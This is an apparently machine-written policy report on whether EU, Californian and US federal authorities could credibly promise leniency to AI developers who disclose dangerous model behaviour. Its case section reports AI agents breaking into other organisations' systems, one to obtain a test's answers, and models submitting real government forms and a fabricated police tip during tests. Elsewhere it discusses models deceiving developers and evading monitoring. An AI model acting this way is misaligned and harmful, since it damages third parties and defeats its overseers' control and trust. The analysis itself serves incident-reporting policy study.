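# Which authorities could credibly grant leniency to AI developers for disclosing dangerous model behaviour

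## Leniency, disclosure and the three authorities

In law enforcement, leniency means reducing or waiving a penalty because the offender disclosed the offence or helped to prove it. Authorities use it where offenders hold most of the evidence. Competition authorities, for instance, have long let the first cartel member to confess escape its fine. AI developers are in a somewhat similar position. Much of what a new model does during training and testing is recorded only in its developer's own logs, so authorities depend heavily on the developer's willingness to disclose it.

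*Dangerous model behaviour* is conduct by a model that causes or threatens serious harm, such as acting outside its authorised task or deceiving its developer. Three US agencies published a narrower definition in October 2026. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), they define a "control incident" as one in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or safeguards their operator has set. The agencies treat an action as instructed, and so exclude it, if an outsider provoked it, for example by planting malicious instructions in text that the agent reads. A developer might still face penalties in that case, so the wider term is more useful for discussing leniency.

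Such events are no longer rare. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga counts roughly 30 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, including Hugging Face, the model-sharing company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July. The co-founder thinks the real number is most likely over 80, but that is a personal tally by someone with a commercial interest in the subject.

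Suppose a developer's engineers discover from old logs that a model under test left its isolated environment and entered another company's server, and nobody outside the developer knows. If the developer reports this, the authorities can warn the server's owner and other developers whose test environments have the same flaw. But the report may also show that the developer ran the test without safeguards it had publicly committed to, which would give the authorities evidence for penalising it.

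Officials tend to want both candour and accountability from developers. Jay Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI that President Trump set up in October 2026. In a television appearance that month, he called for a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue between government and developers, and said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). Both positions are reasonable, but a company lawyer will want to know what happens to a client that discloses behaviour for which it is responsible.

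### Leniency and its neighbours

Several arrangements resemble leniency, and a developer that mistakes one for leniency may disclose dangerous model behaviour expecting protection it does not have.

Leniency in the strict sense requires an offence and a penalty. A regulator grants leniency if, for example, it halves a developer's fine because the developer disclosed its own breach. *Immunity* is leniency that removes the whole penalty.

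*Cooperation credit* is a penalty reduction that the authority decides on afterwards, without having promised it. After an investigation, for example, a regulator might cut the fine by a tenth because the developer's engineers had spent weeks explaining the logs. The developer could not have counted on that reduction when it was deciding whether to disclose. Credit therefore rewards disclosure but does little to encourage it, at least until the authority has granted it often enough for lawyers to see a pattern.

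A *safe harbour* is a rule, set in advance, that stated conduct will not be penalised. Whoever stays within the rule never becomes liable, so there is no offence to forgive. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed one in June 2025. According to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*, her bill would have protected developers that publicly disclosed their models' specifications from most lawsuits over the models' errors, unless they had acted recklessly. This disclosure concerns how a model works in general, so a developer could fully comply without mentioning any particular incident.

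*Confidentiality* limits who learns of a disclosure but does not reduce the penalty. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. By January 2027, a state office will begin publishing anonymised annual summaries of those incidents, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Anonymity spares the developer some embarrassment but does not reduce any civil penalty.

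The last mechanism similar to leniency is a *decision not to prosecute*. A prosecutor may read a developer's report, decide that the evidence of intent is too weak, and close the case. That decision may have nothing to do with the developer's honesty, and unless the prosecutor has signed an agreement, a successor with better evidence may be free to reopen the case. The European Union's AI Act contains a similar but more formal mechanism. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that a developer under scrutiny may offer commitments to address a systemic risk, and that the European Commission can make those commitments binding and declare that no further action is needed. The developer avoids further action in exchange for its future conduct, regardless of whether it disclosed the risk or the Commission discovered it.

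### Why an announcement is not enough

An authority that promises lighter penalties to developers who disclose has an incentive to break that promise once it has the disclosure. It no longer needs the developer's goodwill to get the information, and a full penalty would deter other developers and show the public that someone is in charge. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that a promise worth making now will not be worth keeping later. Developers can foresee this, so they don't disclose.

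A small calculation shows how much trust a promise needs. Let *F* be the full penalty and *L* the reduced one that the authority promises. Let *p* be the chance that the authority would have found out anyway, and *q* the chance, in the developer's estimation, that the authority keeps its word. Silence then costs the developer *pF* on average, and disclosure costs *qL* + (1 − *q*)*F*. Disclosure is the cheaper course only if

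$$q > \frac{(1-p)F}{F-L}$$

If the full penalty is 100 million, the promised penalty for disclosure is 10 million and the chance of discovery is 30%, silence costs the developer 30 million on average. Disclosure costs 10 million if the authority is certain to keep its promise, so the developer should disclose. But if the developer is less than about 78% confident that the authority will keep its promise, it does better to stay silent, despite the nominal 90% discount.

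The confidence a developer needs in the offer depends heavily on the chance of discovery. If a victim is likely to notice and trace the intrusion, making discovery 80% likely, the developer needs only about 22% confidence. If the behaviour never left the developer's own machines, as when a model deceives the people testing it, discovery may be only 5% likely. Silence then costs 5 million on average, which is less than the 10 million the developer would pay under even a perfectly trusted offer. An authority would therefore have to offer something close to immunity, and be believed, to make disclosure worthwhile for the incidents that outsiders are least able to see.

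The sums leave out other things developers care about, including their reputation, public safety and one another's test environments. They also leave out that silence is itself an offence where the law requires a report. A developer that keeps quiet also depends on everyone who saw the logs keeping quiet. Engineers, contractors and compliance staff can report their company anonymously through a European Commission tool and answer follow-up questions without giving their names, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

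There is a decent argument that an authority would keep a promise of leniency. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, the authority will deal with all of them for years, and if it cheats one, the rest will stop talking to it. This incentive holds as long as the authority values future disclosures more than the penalty it could impose now. It is weakest after an incident has done visible harm and the public wants punishment, and it also weakens when the official who made the promise is replaced. An authority also needs past cases to build a reputation for keeping its promises, and the first developer to disclose will have none to judge by.

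Some of that pressure is already visible in Brussels. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent incidents. The same month, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers published an open letter urging EU leaders to follow such requests with every available measure, including fines and the removal of models from the market. The letter does not concern a promise of leniency, but it shows the kind of demands officials would face if they had made one and a developer disclosed a serious incident under it.

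An authority could also keep its promise and still punish the developer. It could promise leniency for a late report, then impose the full penalty for the poor safeguards that the report revealed. A developer therefore needs a *credible promise*, meaning one that its lawyers could rely on because breaking it would be unlawful or would harm the authority.

### Five conditions for a credible promise

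An authority can credibly promise leniency only if there is a penalty to reduce, it has the legal power to reduce that penalty, it can bind itself to do so, the promise covers other enforcers, and there are limits on how anyone may use the disclosure.

An authority can offer leniency only if it can impose a penalty, since otherwise it has nothing to reduce and developers have no reason to fear staying quiet. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year of European enforcement, and that an order to stop using a system until its operator can prove compliance could hurt more than a one-off payment. This is one executive's forecast, but it suggests a limit to leniency, because an authority can sensibly waive a fine for a developer that confesses but can hardly agree to leave a dangerous model on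 the market in return for the disclosure.

The authority that takes a developer's report may lack the legal power to reduce the penalty, because legislators may have fixed the penalty or given the decision to a different body. An investigator may sincerely promise to look after the developer and still have no say in the outcome. The developer's lawyers will look for the statute or rule that lets this authority, and these officials, impose less than the full penalty.

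An authority that can reduce a penalty is usually also free to change its mind and leave the penalty in place, which makes an announcement of leniency hard to trust. To make a binding commitment, the authority has to give up some of that freedom beforehand, for instance through published rules that a court would hold it to or a signed agreement with the developer.

One incident can break several laws, and a promise from one authority usually leaves the others free to act. In the United States, Scott Kupor, the vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has said that the task force plans to work with the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. Private claimants may sue as well. Suppose, in the example above, that the other authorities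 and private claimants could extract a further 60 million once they knew about the incident. Silence would then cost the developer 30% of 160 million, or 48 million, on average. Disclosure would cost 70 million even if the authority kept its promise, so the developer would stay quiet.

A leniency scheme needs limits on how a disclosure can be used, because the disclosure is itself evidence, and often the best available. Without them, the authority could keep its promise about one offence but use the report to pursue another, or pass the report to an agency that made no promise. Confidentiality is a weaker protection, since an official can keep a report from the public and still build a case on it. Strict limits on use can partly make up for a promise that binds only one enforcer, because other agencies and claimants then have to find their own evidence. But if the limits shielded everything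 a report mentioned, a developer with much to hide would have an incentive to mention as much as possible.

### The three authorities

The *AI Office* is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models able to do many distinct tasks. The most capable of these count as having "systemic risk", and their developers have extra duties. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) places the Office inside the Commission's directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology, so it is not an independent agency. The decision also gives it the tasks of investigating possible infringements and helping to prepare the Commission's decisions. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, notes that the Act defines the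 Office as a "function" of the Commission.

Under *Article 88*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it must entrust the work to the Office. The European Commission's *Article 101* also gives the Commission the power to impose fines, which the Court of Justice of the European Union can review. The Office's staff would therefore read a developer's disclosure on behalf of the Commission, but they would not take the final decision on a fine. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. The Office is small for this job. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists more than 125 staff across six units, several of which promote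 AI rather than police it, and Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small.

California's attorney general leads the state's Department of Justice, which enforces state law and represents California in legal matters, as CBS News' *California attorney general race pits Rob Bonta against Michael Gates* explains. Voters elect the attorney general every four years. Rob Bonta, who has held the post since 2021, won re-election on 3 November 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Filipino American Rob Bonta Wins California AG Race After 100th Lawsuit* (2026). The attorney general enforces SB 53's civil penalties, which apply only to "large frontier developers". National Law Review explains that these are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenues above $500 million, affiliates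 included, in the preceding calendar year. The incident reports that the act requires go to the California Office of Emergency Services. California therefore has one body to receive incident reports and another that can seek penalties, whereas in Brussels the Commission does both.

The third authority is the federal government's AI testing centre, *CAISI*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards and measurement agency in the Department of Commerce, and so ultimately answers to the commerce secretary. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. CAISI may therefore see dangerous behaviour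 before any regulator does. It has no power to penalise a developer or compel one to hand anything over. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as guidelines, voluntary agreements, evaluations and coordination with other agencies.

That title is the centre's third name in under two years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (NIST, 2025). The newest name, with "Super Intelligence" and a second S, appeared in autumn 2026. The change was very probably due to President Trump's order of 29 September, which told the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in its communications and non-statutory documents, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces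 AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* used the new name in October. The centre's place within NIST has not changed.

CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA also ask developers to share what they know of incidents and near-misses with CAISI and a centre at the NSA. They make this request in the October guidance that defines control incidents, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports. Sharing is voluntary, though the agencies remind developers to meet any existing legal reporting duties.

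## What developers disclosed in 2026 and how authorities responded

No developer that disclosed dangerous model behaviour in 2026 is known to have been promised leniency. The year's incidents therefore show how developers behave without such a promise, and how authorities treat those that disclose anyway.

### OpenAI and the breach of Hugging Face

In the best-known case, the victim went public before the developer did. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates OpenAI's public disclosure to 21 July.

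Although the delay was only one day, the case is weak evidence that a developer would disclose something outsiders had missed. Hugging Face already knew that someone had broken in, so OpenAI had to consider that investigators might trace the attack back to it. The chance of discovery was high enough to make silence a poor choice, whatever the authorities might do.

On 31 July, a European Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before publishing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The official left open whether the Commission would "follow up more formally". The Commission could not yet fine either company, because its power to do so began two days later.

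Whether OpenAI had to report the breach depends on the jurisdiction. California officials said it fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. In Europe, lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model still being tested. Some think the Act's research exemption covers testing, writes Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. OpenAI had therefore described its conduct to a regulator when it could not tell whether that conduct was an offence.

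US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry specifically about the breach in September, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is running a broader investigation. One of its officials confirmed on 30 September that it covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The disclosure therefore cannot have caused the investigation, though it may have given the FTC more to ask about.

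Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) also includes a lawsuit over the breach in a list of OpenAI's incidents. No regulator's leniency would have prevented the lawsuit.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. On 27 July it sent notice to the three organisations and to Irregular, the company that had helped run the tests. It published its account on 30 July, when it had reached only two of the three organisations.

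Neither of those two had noticed the intrusion. The earliest incidents dated from April and the victims seem to have been unaware of them, which makes this a much better test of candour than the Hugging Face case. The incidents also caused real harm. In one, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published malicious code that ran on 15 systems belonging to other people.

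Anthropic disclosed its incidents even though weighing the possible fines against the chance of discovery would have favoured silence. It may have done so because OpenAI had just disclosed its own incidents, so being found out later would have looked much worse. Anthropic also stood to gain from giving its own account. Its post contrasts its incidents with OpenAI's and classes them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mostly in how people had set up the tests. The legal risk was also modest at the time, since the Commission could not yet impose fines. These circumstances do not make the disclosure less creditable, but they make it weak evidence of what a developer facing a nine-figure penalty would do.

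The post is also unusually frank about what went wrong. Anthropic writes that neither it nor Irregular knew the test machines had live internet access, that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem, and that both companies could have read their records more thoroughly. It adds that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Engineers value this kind of review because people describe mistakes more fully when nobody is looking for someone to blame. But it could be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor, as Hoefer (2026) points out about candid reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. No authority is known to have used Anthropic's post against the company, though nothing obvious would prevent one from doing so.

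Anthropic's first search missed a fourth breach, which took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company found it in August in a further set of test runs with internet access, while assembling records to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, used an automated scan to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found the same four incidents.

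A developer may fail to disclose a breach because it doesn't know about it. In the fourth incident, Anthropic went about seven months without finding the breach in its own records. A promise of leniency could still help in such a case by making developers less afraid of what a search might reveal. An outside reviewer may help more, since Anthropic found this breach only because it was preparing to show its records to someone else.

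Outside testers sometimes report an incident before the developer does. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. Anthropic could not choose whether that incident would become known.

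### The visa forms and the false police tip

After looking for serious breaches, Anthropic looked for minor ones, and in October it published its findings. In the case that drew the most attention, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form but instead submitted the real form on a live State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across several tests. According to Hoefer, the department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

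News reports disagree on how late Anthropic's disclosure was. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) says Anthropic contacted officials on 8 October, and cites a State Department official who dated 19 of the applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts the first application in May 2026 and the other 19 in August 2026. The department therefore learned of most of the applications either two or fourteen months after they were filed. A leniency rule that required prompt disclosure might well treat those two delays differently, although the date Anthropic itself found out would matter most.

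Anthropic disclosed another case at the same time, and its dates are clearer. During a test on 18 July, a Claude model came across a website collecting tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a made-up tip. The website's spam filter caught it before any detective read it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police complained about the delay. Anthropic did not know about the submission for the first 72 of the 81 days. A promise of leniency could have shortened only the remaining nine, because it can only affect what a developer does with something it knows, and shortening the first 72 would have required better monitoring.

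The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded to these disclosures by calling the incidents unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems, HuffPost Greece reports. It also warned all developers that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It had no penalty ready for Anthropic, as far as outsiders can tell, and it did not promise better treatment for companies that report sooner.

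Anthropic imposed the main practical consequence on itself. It had already cut off live internet access for its cybersecurity tests and some other high-risk tests, and it now did so for all internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this sort of behaviour. This makes the tests less realistic. An authority could have demanded the same change and would probably have considered it a success.

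### OpenAI in Australia and Google's Gemini

Developers were less forthcoming in two other cases. In one, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI was slow to tell the Australian government. An Australian inquiry followed. Both the access and the delay gave the authorities reason to be angry, so it is difficult to say how much of the inquiry OpenAI could have avoided by reporting promptly. A government would have reason to investigate an intrusion into its health system however it found out.

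On 18 September, after press reports, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) groups the incident with those that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported. In July, Anthropic had disclosed that its models also entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, but it announced this itself rather than confirming press reports.

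A leniency scheme ought to treat Google and Anthropic differently, but no authority is known to have treated Google more harshly for waiting. In Brussels the opposite might appear true, since press reports of official questioning named Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The Commission's information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the Office.

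One set of requests covered the safety and security of models, independent outside evaluation, and how providers monitor models once they are on the market. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has said they include developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set covered copyright and training data and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office.

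Mondaq describes the requests to providers of general-purpose models as legally binding, and the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which makes them sound optional. For some AI systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request, and risks a fine only if it answers misleadingly. If a general-purpose model provider's answers fall short, the Office can evaluate the model, and the Commission can order changes or restrict the model's sale.

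In October Euronews linked the safety requests to the summer's incidents. It reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office sent formal requests because it judged those documents insufficient. Constantin repeats this but cautions that her own outlet had not verified it. Virkkunen confirmed in a speech in Dublin on 14 October that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, but she did not name the companies. The August requests covered the same topics, so Euronews was probably describing those.

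If that account is accurate, voluntary disclosure did not spare either company a compulsory request, but there is reason to doubt that disclosure prompted the requests. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under the Act, which suggests that the Office was questioning the whole group. Timing can explain Google's absence from the Euronews account, since Google confirmed its incident several weeks after the requests went out.

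The Office sent its formal copyright requests to companies that had stayed away from its informal talks, which implies that a company could avoid a request by attending. This is a minor benefit of cooperating, because a formal request costs the recipient legal fees and exposes it to a fine for a bad answer. It falls well short of leniency, since the Office made no known promise beforehand.

The Commission also convened a special meeting of its panel of independent scientists on 9 October to discuss the incidents, according to the Commission's page on the panel. A developer that discloses a failure would hope for this kind of response, in which experts study the failure and nobody pays a fine. But the formal requests were running at the same time, and a company that gives facts to the scientists has no known assurance that those facts will be kept out of the formal process.

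### The position in December 2026

By early December, no authority was publicly known to have fined a developer over any of these incidents or promised leniency to one. An authority could have promised leniency privately, but that would do little to encourage other developers to disclose, because they could not rely on a promise they did not know about.

The absence of fines does not show that the Commission rewarded developers for coming forward. It had held its powers for only four months, and *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express, describes the requests as a preliminary step that can lead to investigations. As far as is publicly known, Google had not been fined either, even though it had waited for the press instead of coming forward. The Commission may also doubt its legal position. Four members of the European Parliament say that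 the current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replies that the Act applies from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. This claim is broader than the one his colleague made to Punto Informatico's source, and no court has ruled on either.

The Commission faces political pressure both to impose fines and to hold back. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that in July researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the regime's credibility depended on penalties. Around the same time, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different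 law. If the Commission hesitates to fine OpenAI, the reason may be concern about Washington's reaction rather than OpenAI's honesty.

Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November, and they and outside groups have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One House Democrat, Lori Trahan, was reworking a bill to expand incident reporting. These plans would make it riskier for developers to stay silent, but they would not help a company worried about what happens after it reports. To address that problem, GovAI recommends that policymakers pilot safe harbours for candid, early reporting.

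The larger problem is that only public cases can be compared. Any developers that found something similar in their records and said nothing are missing, so nobody can tell whether silence would have served OpenAI or Anthropic better. These cases show that some developers will disclose without a promise of leniency, at least when a rival has just disclosed and fines are not imminent. No authority has yet imposed a large fine based on a disclosure, so it is unknown whether developers would keep disclosing after one did.

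In the table, delays run from the incident to the first known notification unless stated otherwise.

| Case | Who disclosed it | Delay | Recipient | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 8 days from the end of the attack to OpenAI's public statement, 1 day after it identified its agents | European Commission, then the public | Senate inquiry, lawsuit, reported Commission information request |
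| Anthropic models' breach of three organisations, from April | Anthropic | Three to four months for the earliest, 3 days after discovery | Affected organisations, Irregular, European Commission, then the public | Reported Commission information request |
| Anthropic model's fourth breach, January | Anthropic | Found in August, about seven months later | Affected parties, then the public | None known |
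| OpenAI agent's access to an Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI | OpenAI reported late | Australian government | Australian inquiry |
| Anthropic model's 20 visa forms | Anthropic | Two or fourteen months for 19 forms, depending on the account, and five months for the other | US officials | Warning to all developers from the Super Intelligence Force |
| Anthropic model's false tip to Philadelphia police, July | Anthropic | 81 days, of which 9 came after discovery | Philadelphia police | Public criticism from the police |
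| Gemini model's access to three companies | Google, after press reports | Google confirmed it on 18 September | The public | None known |

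## Which disclosures are compulsory and which reveal a breach

OpenAI and Anthropic admitted in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. But a break-in by a model is not automatically an offence by its developer, so some disclosures reveal no offence for which an authority could grant leniency.

### Four kinds of disclosure

A developer may disclose *dangerous behaviour that breaks no rule*. Suppose a model under test tries to copy itself to another machine, a safeguard stops it, and the developer followed all its published procedures. The developer faces no penalty, so an authority has nothing to waive. It may still want to avoid bad press or a lawsuit, but it would need confidentiality or a safe harbour for that.

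The same disclosure might instead show that the developer *broke a rule or its own published safety framework*. In California, breaking the framework can also break the law, because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and makes it an offence not to follow it. In Europe, a framework is part of how a developer shows that it complies with the AI Act, so departing from it suggests a breach without proving one. Developers write these frameworks themselves, so those that promise the most caution have the most need of leniency. A developer that promised to monitor every test in real time would break SB 53 if it left one test unmonitored, while a rival that promised only "appropriate" monitoring might not.

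A developer may also *report an incident late*. The delay is an offence even if the incident was nobody's fault. The Californian and European deadlines both run from when the developer learns of the incident, so late discovery does not by itself make a report late. Anthropic found its fourth breach about seven months after the event, and any deadline would have started only at that point.

Finally, a developer may *correct an earlier false statement*. SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bans large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's first count of its breaches was one too low, but if that count was reasonable and made in good faith, correcting it reveals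 no violation that would need leniency. The exemption would not cover a developer that said its test machines were offline when its engineers knew they were not.

### The European duty

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. They must also tell national authorities where appropriate.

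A *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025), which quotes this definition, notes that the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined. For example, it is unclear how much damage to a company's servers would count as "serious harm to property".

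The Code of Practice is more specific. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted this voluntary document, which developers can follow to comply with the Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* gives signatories between two and 15 days to first report an incident, depending on the harm. They must report even if they only suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that their model was involved. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

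The Code sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, although the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention them. A signatory whose model hacks another company therefore knows roughly what to do. A developer that has not signed could argue that the hack did no serious harm to property and that no report was due. The Code sets no deadline for reporting near misses, which it defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories need to mention a near miss only when it seems connected to an incident they are reporting.

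The final report must include a root cause analysis that covers any safeguards that failed or that the model got around. A developer that reports fully will therefore sometimes give the AI Office evidence that it broke another rule. The Code says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission makes the same point with its reporting template, according to act legal. This should stop officials from treating the report itself as a confession, but it does not prevent the Commission from fining the developer for what the report describes.

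### The Californian duty and CAISI's lack of one

SB 53 has a narrower trigger. A *critical safety incident* is any of these four events:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
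- deception by a frontier model against its developer, to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception within an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

Two of the four events depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which has a very high threshold. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

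A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The standard report gives the date of the incident, a brief description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

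| Event | First report due | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury from a critical safety incident | 24 hours | SB 53 |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU Code of Practice |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days | EU Code of Practice |
| Death | 10 days | EU Code of Practice |
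| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | EU Code of Practice |
| Any other critical safety incident | 15 days | SB 53 |

Large frontier developers must also send the Office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They file these summaries through the same confidential portal as incident reports, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Through these summaries, the state could learn of worrying behaviour that never became an incident, but the duty works only if the assessments are good. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that companies have a reason to skip or weaken risk assessments if reporting depends on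 them and the law sets no minimum standard.

Developers share information with CAISI voluntarily, so a late report to it breaks no duty. A report may still reveal a breach of SB 53 or the AI Act.

California could make a federal standard binding on some developers. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that opts to follow the designated standard then counts as complying with California's reporting rules, but violates SB 53 if it fails to meet that standard. If CAISI published suitable guidance and the Office designated it, California's attorney general could in principle penalise a developer that opted to follow the guidance and then didn't, even though it is voluntary at federal level. The Office is not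 known to have designated any federal standard.

### The Hugging Face breach and a staged deception

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said at a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported in September 2026. A spokesperson for the Office told the site that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

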